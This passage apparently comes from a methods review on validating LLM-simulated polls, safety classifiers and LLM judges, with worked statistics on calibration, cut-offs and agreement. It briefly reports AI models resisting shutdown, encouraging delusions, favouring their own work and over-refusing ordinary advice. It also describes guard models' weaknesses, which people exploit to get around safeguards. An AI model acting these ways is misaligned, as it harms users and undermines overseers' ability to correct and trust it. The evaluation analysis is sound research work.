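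The differences between groups are smaller than those between models but follow a clear pattern. Averaged over the ten models, alignment was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a difference of 0.09, or nearly one point per answer on a question with ten options. Muslims had the lowest score of any social group, 0.035 below the average, and Protestants scored 0.051 higher than the lowest-scoring religious groups. People who found it easiest to live on their income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest. People with more education also scored higher, while women scored only 0.01 higher than men.

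Wightman and colleagues then reweighted each country so that all had a similar mix of age, education, income and other characteristics. The differences between countries barely shrank, so Bulgaria's low score doesn't simply come from having fewer rich or highly educated people. They also checked whether some groups score lower because they give more extreme answers. Extreme answers didn't explain the main pattern, though they may account for part of it, especially for the two models that favour the midpoint.

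### Worst-group error and errors that cancel

Worst-group error is the largest $R_g$, where $R_g$ is the average error in group $g$. For any mixture of the groups, with shares $q_g$ that add up to 1, the overall error $\sum_g q_g R_g$ cannot exceed the worst-group error. Worst-group error therefore remains an upper limit on overall error if a model's users later come from a different mix of these groups, as long as the error within each group stays the same.

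Worst-group accuracy became well known through research on training. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group. They then trained the network to minimise the largest group error, and added strong penalties that kept it from fitting the training images perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, while average accuracy fell only to 96.6%.

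In the classifier, every image has its own error, so the overall figure must lie between the best group's and the worst group's. Polls work differently, because their error is usually a gap between two percentages. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and its simulated percentage is off by $e_g$, with a plus or minus sign, the overall error is

$$e = \sum_g w_g e_g$$

and errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, the two parties are equally large, and a simulation gives 68% and 32%. Overall support is 50% in both the survey and the simulation, although the simulation is 12 points off for each party.

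*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes the same point and recommends reporting worst-group performance next to the average. It also advises researchers to choose the groups before validating a simulation, based on the decision they have to make. Otherwise they can pick groups that make the result look good or bad.

### Why the largest group error tends to be too high

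The largest group error can be high by chance alone. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts that support for a policy is 50% in each of ten groups, and an evaluator checks it against a survey with 50 people per group. Each group's survey result has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the evaluator should expect an average error of 5.6 points and a worst-group error of about 13 points, even though the simulator's predictions are exactly right. With 500 people per group, these expected errors fall to 1.8 and 4.2 points.

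Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that this upward bias affects many common measures of the differences between groups, including the largest deviation from the average. For the variance between $K$ groups, they give its exact size:

$$\text{expected variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s result. An evaluator can therefore estimate the added term and subtract it. Ordinary bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds the same kind of noise a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract that as well. On a widely used income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences in a model's performance between groups. After the correction, the differences were no longer significant.

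Leaving out small groups would avoid the noise but hide the people whom the evaluation may most need to cover. Evaluators can instead use data from other groups to help estimate results for small ones. *SureMap* (2024) describes the two extremes: using each group's own average, or using the overall average for every group. The overall average is much less noisy but wrong whenever the groups truly differ, so better methods combine the two. This matters most for groups defined by a combination of characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses diabetes data in which almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 people.

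### Verasight's simulated polls

Verasight, which sells surveys of its own human panel, has published a series of tests of simulated polls. It has a commercial interest in the simulations failing, but it reports its designs and many of its numbers in detail.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American adults and had several OpenAI models predict each person's answers from their age, sex, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. On approval of President Trump, the average error per answer option ranged from 4 points for the best model, GPT-4o-mini, to 23 for the worst. GPT-4o-mini's predictions gave 39% approval, compared with 42% in the survey.

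GPT-4o-mini's average error was 8 points for groups defined by race and age, and Morris warns of errors of up to 30 points in small groups. In the simulation, 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% in the survey. Yet the correlation between simulated and real percentages across subgroups was 0.93, and someone who saw only that figure would have little reason to suspect a 15-point error for Black respondents.

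Chance can't plausibly explain that error, because the standard error of the survey figure would be around 3 points if about 190 of the 1,500 respondents were Black. The 30-point figure is a less certain estimate of the model's error, since a group of 30 people has a standard error of up to 9 points and Morris looked at many groups. Later Verasight reports give the average subgroup error in this first test as about 10 points rather than 8.

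GPT-4o-mini did worse on a question about zoning rules, which had come up after its training data ended. In the survey, 28% wanted to limit local zoning rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% didn't know. In the simulation, the shares were 59%, 41% and 0%.

More information about each person did not reliably reduce errors. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, added records of whether people had voted and their opinion of Trump's tariffs, and also tried the newer GPT-5. The version that came within a point on voting intentions for Congress was the worst of the four on Trump's approval, and the most detailed version missed opinion on immigration by 11.3 points. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, tested GPT-5.2 on 52 questions that other researchers had submitted. The average error was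 14.5 points, and it ranged from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care.

Morris, Leff and Enns made the strongest attempt to simulate survey respondents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (June 2026). They drew 1,000 profiles from census data and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to assign each profile a likely party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability of each answer for each profile. The average error across 16 political questions was 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points for voting intentions and 2.1 for Trump's approval, close to what a repeated human poll of 1,000 people would show, but 12.8 points for how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026.

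The average errors by party were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. All three are well above the overall error of 6.6 points because errors cancelled between the parties. The simulation made Democrats too conservative and Republicans too liberal, pulling both towards an even split.

How the team built the profiles may have contributed to the party errors. Separate statistical models assigned party, ideology and past vote from demographic and geographic data, so Democrats who voted for Trump could be more common among the profiles than in reality. This would shrink the differences between the parties before GPT-5.4 answered any questions. The size of the party errors is therefore evidence about the whole procedure, not only the language model.

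### Academic tests of simulated polls

The closest independent check is *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft that Shor, Kennedy and Austin released in January 2026. They had a wide range of models imitate 17,673 respondents to a large American election survey from 2021 and predict their views on 30 policy issues. The table compares average errors, in percentage points, for GPT-3.5 in this study and for Verasight's digital twins.

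| Test | Overall | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 16 questions | 6.6 | 13.8 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Shor and colleagues, 30 issues | 10.3 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 29.5 |

In both tests, the overall error was smaller than the error for any party. Small samples can't explain this in Shor and colleagues' data, because the survey included 4,804 Republicans and the standard error for them is at most 0.7 points. The median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats in every model Shor and colleagues list, including newer ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

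The draft says that accuracy falls for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but its detailed results for GPT-3.5 don't support this example. The average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.0 for White Republicans, so the model seems to be inaccurate for Republicans in general.

The direction of the error also differs from that in Verasight's latest test. Most models in the draft put the parties further apart than they really are, which Shor and colleagues attribute to partisan stereotypes. Evaluators therefore can't correct simulated polls with a general rule such as "move the parties closer together".

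The same draft shows that models with similar correlations can differ widely in the size of their errors. Shor and colleagues combined each person's 30 answers into a position on a single left–right scale, once from the real answers and once from the simulated ones. Across 27 models, the correlation between the two positions stayed between 0.70 and 0.76, while the mean squared difference ranged from 0.53 to 1.15. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest correlation, but its mean squared difference was about 60% larger than that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

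Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (May 2026) explains why Pew doesn't use simulated respondents in its polls. It says studies, including some of Pew's own, have found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Like Verasight, Pew relies on surveying people for its work, but it is non-commercial. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which uses the WVS, reports that simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations over 27 questions, and that a simulated person's answers overlapped with those of the matching real person only about 40% of the time.

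González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, reported a more favourable result from Chile, in work partly funded by a consultancy. They compared simulated answers with 1,482 face-to-face interviews and found accuracy and F1-scores above 0.90 on questions about trust in institutions. The F1-score combines the share of an answer's real cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it gives that answer. Such scores can be easy to reach when opinion is lopsided. If 92% of people distrust political parties, a simulator that has everyone distrust them is 92% accurate, and its F1-score for that answer is 0.96. The researchers also found large differences between questions, and they ask for further tests of the distributions before anyone relies on the method.

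### Simulated groups that agree too much

In the 92% example, the simulator's accuracy is high but its simulated people all agree. Researchers have found milder versions of this compressed variance since the early studies of simulated respondents, such as *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024), which used GPT-3.5.

A simulation can match the variance of a whole population even when it makes every group too uniform. Suppose a country has two equally large parties, and 70% of one and 30% of the other support a policy. In a simulation, the figures are 95% and 5%. Both the country and the simulation have 50% overall support and a total variance of 0.25 in the yes-or-no answers. But the average variance within a party drops from 0.21 to 0.05, because the simulation has replaced most of the disagreement inside the parties with disagreement between them. *Necessary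 for What?* (2026) points out that researchers often validate simulations by checking whether they reproduce known links between demographics and opinions. A model that uses only the group label can pass this check.

Morris and Leff found that, on questions that allowed several answers, 27 of the 77 options were each chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of simulated respondents. GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of the options, including one that 40% of people chose.

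Morris and Leff also found that the simulated percentages rose by only 0.82 points for each one-point rise in the survey percentages, and took this as a sign that the model avoids extreme percentages. That doesn't follow from the slope alone, because the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the simulated spread to the survey spread. If the correlation was 0.82, the simulated percentages were spread as widely as the real ones.

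*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (November 2026), a preregistered study, distinguishes more clearly between ranking questions and estimating how much answers vary. Simulated respondents ranked 22 questions by their average answer fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.71, but agreed with each other more than people did. After further training on an earlier wave of the survey, the model could also rank the questions by how much people disagreed about them, but it still underestimated the amount of disagreement. A researcher could therefore use such a model to find the most divisive questions, but not to estimate how divided people are.

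In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole respondents rather than answers to single questions. They described each respondent by answers to 100 questions and measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would.

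| Method | World Values Survey | American election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also uses correlations between answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The two simple methods had access to the human answers, so the comparison is unfair to the language models. But drawing each answer separately produces simulated people whose opinions are unrelated to one another, and the language models covered the population even less well than that baseline. Larger models and more reasoning brought some results close to or below the baseline, but none matched the statistical model.

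Kumagae and Kaneko also measured distances in the other direction, from simulated people to real ones. The result for Llama 3.3 70B on the WVS was 0.72, which means its simulated people were unusually close to real people. Yet many real people had no close simulated counterpart. This happens when a model produces many versions of a typical person and few unusual ones. Some other models had results above 1, which means they produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

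Comparing the correlations between questions doesn't reliably detect these failures either. By one such summary score, the separately drawn answers matched the human sample about as well as one half of that sample matched the other.

When simulated answers vary too little, the results also look too certain. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the standard deviation halves the apparent uncertainty. Adding simulated respondents reduces it further without making the model more accurate. In Verasight's digital-twin test, going from 500 to 5,000 profiles would reduce the usual margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4, but the actual error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

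## Safety classifiers and automated judges: ranking, calibration and fixed cut-offs

A safety classifier has to decide whether each message is harmful, whereas a simulated poll only needs its overall percentages to be right. Chatbot developers run these classifiers, also called guard models, on users' requests and the chatbot's answers. Most are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of the word "unsafe" is the message's score, and the message counts as harmful if that score reaches a cut-off, often 0.5.

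Evaluators often measure how well a safety classifier's scores rank messages by harm. Like a correlation, a ranking measure can be perfect even when the classifier misses every harmful message.

### AUROC and binned calibration error

AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. If $s_+$ is the score of the harmful case and $s_-$ the score of the harmless one, then

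$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for scores that perfectly separate harmful from harmless cases. The curve plots the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags) against the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags) at every possible cut-off.

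AUROC is closely related to Kendall's correlation. It counts how many pairs of one harmful and one harmless case are in the right order, so it stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier scores ten prompts:

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five harmless | 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44 |
| Five harmful | 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49 |

AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 flags nothing. A cut-off of 0.445 would separate the prompts perfectly, but a developer would need labelled prompts to find it.

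To measure calibration, evaluators sort the cases into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its cases that are harmful. The binned calibration error, usually called expected calibration error or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|h_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of cases, $h_b$ is the share of harmful cases in the bin and $\bar{s}_b$ is their average score. Studies of guard models, such as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), replace $\bar{s}_b$ with average confidence and $h_b$ with accuracy. A score of 0.2 then counts as 80% confidence that a prompt is harmless, and the evaluator checks how often such verdicts are right.

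The calibration error depends on how the scores are binned. A single bin from 0.4 to 0.5 holds all ten prompts. Their average score is 0.445 and half of them are harmful, so the calibration error is only 0.055. Splitting the bin at 0.45 gives gaps of 0.42 for the harmless prompts and 0.53 for the harmful ones, which raises the calibration error to 0.475. In the wide bin, the scores that were too high for harmless prompts offset the scores that were too low for harmful ones.

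### Calibration of published guard models

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. They tested the models on six datasets that mix safe and unsafe texts, and on a seventh, PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

They measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and AUPRC averages it over all cut-offs. Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, but it also rises when harmful cases are more common. They measured decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 with the F1-score, which combines precision with the detection rate. The table shows averages for seven of the models. The calibration error also covers PHTest.

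| Guard model | Ranking (AUPRC) | F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.138 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.109 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.088 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.095 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.258 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.198 |

Qwen3Guard 8B ranks cases most accurately of all 13 models, but it is less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3, which ranks them noticeably worse.

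The contrast is sharpest for ShieldGemma 2B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot responses, where its AUPRC was 0.91 but its F1-score was 0.26. If nearly all of its flags were correct, it caught only about 15% of the unsafe responses. About half of the responses were unsafe, because Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that came with both a safe and an unsafe response. Flagging every response would therefore have given an F1-score of about 0.67.

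A developer could choose a lower cut-off for ShieldGemma, but choosing the best one requires knowing how common harmful messages will be. Developers often don't know this, so Lek and colleagues used 0.5 for every model. A cut-off that works on one dataset may also fail on another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that classifies a case only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the threshold on development data so that the guard would classify 80% of cases itself. On three new benchmarks, a version without special calibration training classified only 34% to 42%.

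Average calibration errors can also hide large differences between datasets. Granite Guardian 2B had an error of 0.03 on one set of responses but 0.65 on PHTest, where it recognised only 28% of the harmless prompts as harmless. ShieldGemma 2B had an error of only 0.06 on PHTest but 0.42 on BeaverTails, another set of responses. As with worst-group error, a developer can learn more about the risk from the error on the worst dataset than from the average.

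Calibration error gives no extra weight to very confident mistakes. Log loss does, because it averages $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A classifier that always answers 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 did much worse than that, with a log loss of 1.69, while NemoGuard had a log loss of 0.50, even though the two models had almost the same calibration error. A wrong verdict given with 99.9% confidence has a loss of 6.9, so a fairly small share of such verdicts is enough to explain the difference.

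According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of safety judges, the 2024 work on guard-model calibration found that guard models tend to be overconfident. Their calibration got worse when people tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards or when the responses came from a different chatbot.

Developers can sometimes repair poor calibration without retraining. In temperature scaling, they divide the log-odds of each score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a positive constant fitted on labelled cases. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that this reduced a guard model's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. But it also keeps every score on the same side of 0.5, because the log-odds of 0.5 are zero. It would not help with the ten prompts that scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Moving those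 scores above 0.5 requires adding a constant to the log-odds as well.

### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

Most messages to a chatbot are harmless, so a guard model needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every harmful message. Developers therefore need a high detection rate at very low false-alarm rates, but AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates.

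Suppose a test contains 50 harmful prompts, 900 plainly harmless ones and 50 harmless ones that look harmful. A classifier gives all the plainly harmless prompts low scores but can't tell the other two kinds apart. Each harmful prompt scores above all 900 easy prompts and, on average, above half of the 50 difficult ones, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{900 + 25}{950} \approx 0.97$$

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the classifier can flag only nine or ten of the 950 harmless prompts. These all come from the 50 difficult ones, so the cut-off has to be high enough to exclude four fifths of that group. The harmful prompts have the same spread of scores as the difficult harmless ones, so the cut-off also excludes four fifths of the harmful prompts. The classifier therefore detects only about 20% of harmful prompts, despite an AUROC of 0.97.

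Detection can also collapse when too many scores are tied. Na compared two guard models that check a chatbot's responses to texts and images. GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, while ResponseGuard, which Na developed, computes a score directly. Their F1-scores were almost equal, at 0.766 and 0.773, but 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were practically 0 or 1. A cut-off treats tied responses alike, so if more than 1% of harmless responses score 1, flagging the responses that score 1 pushes the false-alarm rate above 1%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

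Good calibration doesn't guarantee few false alarms either. ResponseGuard can check a chatbot's answer after every sentence as it is written, and stop it as soon as the score reaches the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. Na chose this cut-off to stop harmful answers early, and a developer who wanted fewer interruptions would have to accept missing more harmful answers.

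Calibrated scores were more useful for deciding which cases to refer to someone else. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2% on all cases, but 5.5% on the half that remained after referring its least confident predictions.

### Bloom's judge and the cut-off of 7

AI developers also use cut-offs to measure how often a model misbehaves. Bloom, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, automates this measurement. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and language models write scenarios and hold the conversations. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed the behaviour. Bloom's main metric, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

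In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on four behaviours, using three sets of 100 transcripts for each pairing of model and behaviour and Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2 Thinking encouraged delusions in 2% of transcripts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88%.

To validate the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. They ask how "well-calibrated" the judge is against human judgment, and report a Spearman correlation of 0.86. But a Spearman correlation only measures how similarly the judge and the humans rank the transcripts. It would be the same if the judge's scores were all higher by a fixed amount, so it doesn't show whether the judge is well-calibrated.

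Other judges had lower correlations with the hand-labelled scores. These are six of the 11 that the researchers tested:

| Judge model | Spearman's correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

With only 40 transcripts, the rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.74 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1 and −0.08 to 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying those two models' mistakes. When the models judged the same transcript several times, GPT-5's scores also varied much more than the Claude models' scores, which tends to lower a correlation.

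The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours and the whole range of scores, which probably made all the correlations higher than they would be in a test of a single behaviour.

### Agreement at the extremes

The researchers address the objection that a correlation doesn't test a cut-off. They say they mostly use the scores to decide whether a behaviour is present, so they care less about matching human scores across the whole scale than about good calibration at the extremes. They therefore sorted the transcripts into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10) scores. Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed most consistently on low and high scores. The researchers examined the few transcripts that one side scored low and the other high, and found no systematic error. These disagreements came from technical or jargon-heavy transcripts and different readings of borderline behaviour.

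This comparison supports the elicitation rate better than the correlation does, because the boundary between medium and high is the cut-off for the rate. It would reveal a judge that scored everything several points too low. But the search for systematic errors covered only disagreements between low and high. The rate also changes when people give a transcript a 7 and the judge gives it a 6, and a slightly lenient judge would make many such errors without confusing low with high.

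Suppose people and a judge score five transcripts from each of two models, and the judge is always one point too lenient:

| | Human scores | Judge's scores | Rate by human scores | Rate by judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 3, 7, 7, 7 | 1, 2, 6, 6, 6 | 60% | 0% |
| Model B | 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 40% | 40% |

The judge puts the ten transcripts in the same order as people do, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Yet model A's rate falls from 60% to zero, and model B now appears to misbehave more often than model A. The average scores, which Bloom can also report, fall by one point for both models, so the difference between the models stays the same.

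An offset of one point changes the rate by the share of transcripts that people would score exactly 7. This seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 2% and 88%. But most of OpenAI's GPT models had rates between 53% and 61% for self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour their own work when acting as judges. A small offset could change the order of these models if some have more transcripts near the cut-off than others.

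A judge that is more lenient towards its own model family, as Morabito and colleagues found GPT-5 to be, would be a more serious problem. In Bloom, Opus 4.1 judged other Claude models, and these had the lowest rates overall. It was clearly not lenient towards all Claude models, because it gave itself a rate of 85% for self-preservation, or resisting shutdown and replacement. But 40 transcripts are too few to compare its errors on different developers' models.

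### How configuration changed Bloom's rates and rankings

Bloom has also passed a test that doesn't depend on hand-labelled scores. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours, such as defending inanimate objects, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, but it doesn't show whether a rate Bloom reports, such as 40%, is accurate.

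The rates depend on the set-up as well as on the tested model. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations instead of Opus 4.1, it barely brought out one of the odd behaviours, increasingly peppy replies. The difference from the ordinary model was about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 points when other models conducted the conversations. Repeating the same scenario could also change its score. Across five runs of each of 50 scenarios, scores varied most where the average was in the middle of the scale, so these scenarios can easily fall on either side of a cut-off.

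To find out whether rankings were steadier than rates, they measured self-preferential bias in four Claude models under different settings. They summarised the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. If $m$ settings each rank $n$ models, $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

W is 1 if all settings give the same ranking. But it is never negative, and completely random rankings give an average of $1/m$ for $m$ settings, or 0.25 for four. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings is easier to interpret, and equals $(mW-1)/(m-1)$ when there are no ties.

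| What the researchers varied | Number of settings | Kendall's W | p-value | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 5 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Length of the conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning effort of the evaluator | 4 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to the number of examples and the length of the conversation, and more sensitive to reasoning effort. This is generous, because the agreement between rankings could come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, which was the least biased model in nearly all settings. If one of four models always ranks as least biased and chance decides the order of the other three, Kendall's W averages $0.6 + 0.4/m$, where $m$ is the number of rankings compared, or about 0.7. The reported values of 0.66 and 0.63 are no higher than this. The experiment therefore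 supports ranking Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased of the four, but gives little reason to trust the order of the others.

### High agreement when nearly every case is positive

The choice of cut-off can matter even more when most cases lie above it. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models behave as mental health counsellors. GPT-4o-mini played the clients and judged the harm in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted every score of 2 or more as a clinically significant failure, although the judge's instructions label a 2 "minimal concern". By this standard, the models failed in 91% to almost 100% of the tests.

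Two experts independently gave a verdict of harmful or not harmful on 100 conversations. The published precision and detection rates are enough to work out the underlying counts:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a clear verdict | 91 | 90 |
| Harmful according to the expert | 82 | 67 |
| Agreement between judge and expert | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |
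| Harmless conversations that the judge flagged | 5 of 9 | 14 of 23 |
| Agreement if the judge had flagged everything | 90.1% | 74.4% |

A program that flagged every conversation would have agreed with expert A more often than the judge did, although Lee and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. The judge rarely missed a conversation that an expert considered harmful, but it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The exact false-alarm rate is uncertain because there were few harmless conversations.

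Such a judge can produce a very high failure rate almost regardless of how the counsellors behave. If the judge gave a score below 2, the system revised the client's messages and tried again, up to five times. If the judge wrongly flagged half of all harmless conversations, and its errors were independent, a harmless counsellor would still fail 97% of the time within five attempts. The errors are probably not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the example shows why validating single verdicts isn't enough here.

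Lee and colleagues also had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, apply the same cut-off. It agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 41% to 62% of the counsellors' replies, depending on which model wrote them. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences in the counsellors' behaviour. Some counsellors' replies may well be harder to judge, but both judges scored the same replies, so at least one of them was often wrong.

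### Judge reliability by criterion and harm category

An overall agreement figure can combine harms that judges recognise easily with harms on which they have no common standard. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge GPT-4o-mini's responses to two sets of requests. The first set of 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The second set of 56 concerned overt harms such as violence and crime. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the English responses, with the average percentage of matching answers in brackets.

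| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it refuse the request? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

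The judges agreed on helpfulness 90% of the time for both kinds of request, but alpha was 0.19 for one and 0.78 for the other. Nearly all the advice counted as helpful, so judges could agree often even if their ratings didn't depend on what the response said.

Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to account for much of the disagreement about safety. It called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges called most of it safe. If five judges accept nearly everything and a sixth rejects most of it, two judges picked at random will agree about three quarters of the time, but alpha will be near zero. Haiku's disagreement with the others works like a difference in cut-offs. It might even rank the responses much as they do, but we can't tell from yes-or-no answers.

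Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results show how consistent the judges are, not which of them is right. A judge can also be consistent because it gives every response the same verdict, in which case it can't identify the unsafe ones. When the researchers translated the responses into five other languages, GPT-4o-mini gave all the advice the same safety verdict in every language, so its agreement with itself was 100%.

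In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters scored 6,642 responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. Four specialised safety judges labelled the same responses. For one of them, JailJudge, the AUROC on responses from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the request was made. When the AUROC is near 0.5, changing the cut-off can't help, because the scores contain almost no information about which responses are harmful.

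These figures apply to difficult cases. To save effort, the researchers had people label only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, the classifier's AUROC was 0.97 on the whole test but would have been 0.5 on the 100 prompts that were harmful or looked harmful. The judges may therefore still be useful on ordinary responses. The results matter most directly for safety tests that count every flagged response as a failure of the tested model, because false alarms inflate the failure rate. Evaluators can correct that rate if they know how often the judge is wrong.

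The judges' accuracy also varied between harm categories, which included cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. So an evaluation with many cases from an easy category can make a judge look reliable for a harder one. Accuracy also differed widely between individual requests. When the researchers kept only the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of this gain is probably luck, because they chose the requests using the same results.

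Agreement between judges wasn't a reliable sign that a request was easy. On several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous but mostly contradicted the human labels. A developer who replaces human validation with a panel of judges could mistake a shared error for a reliable result.

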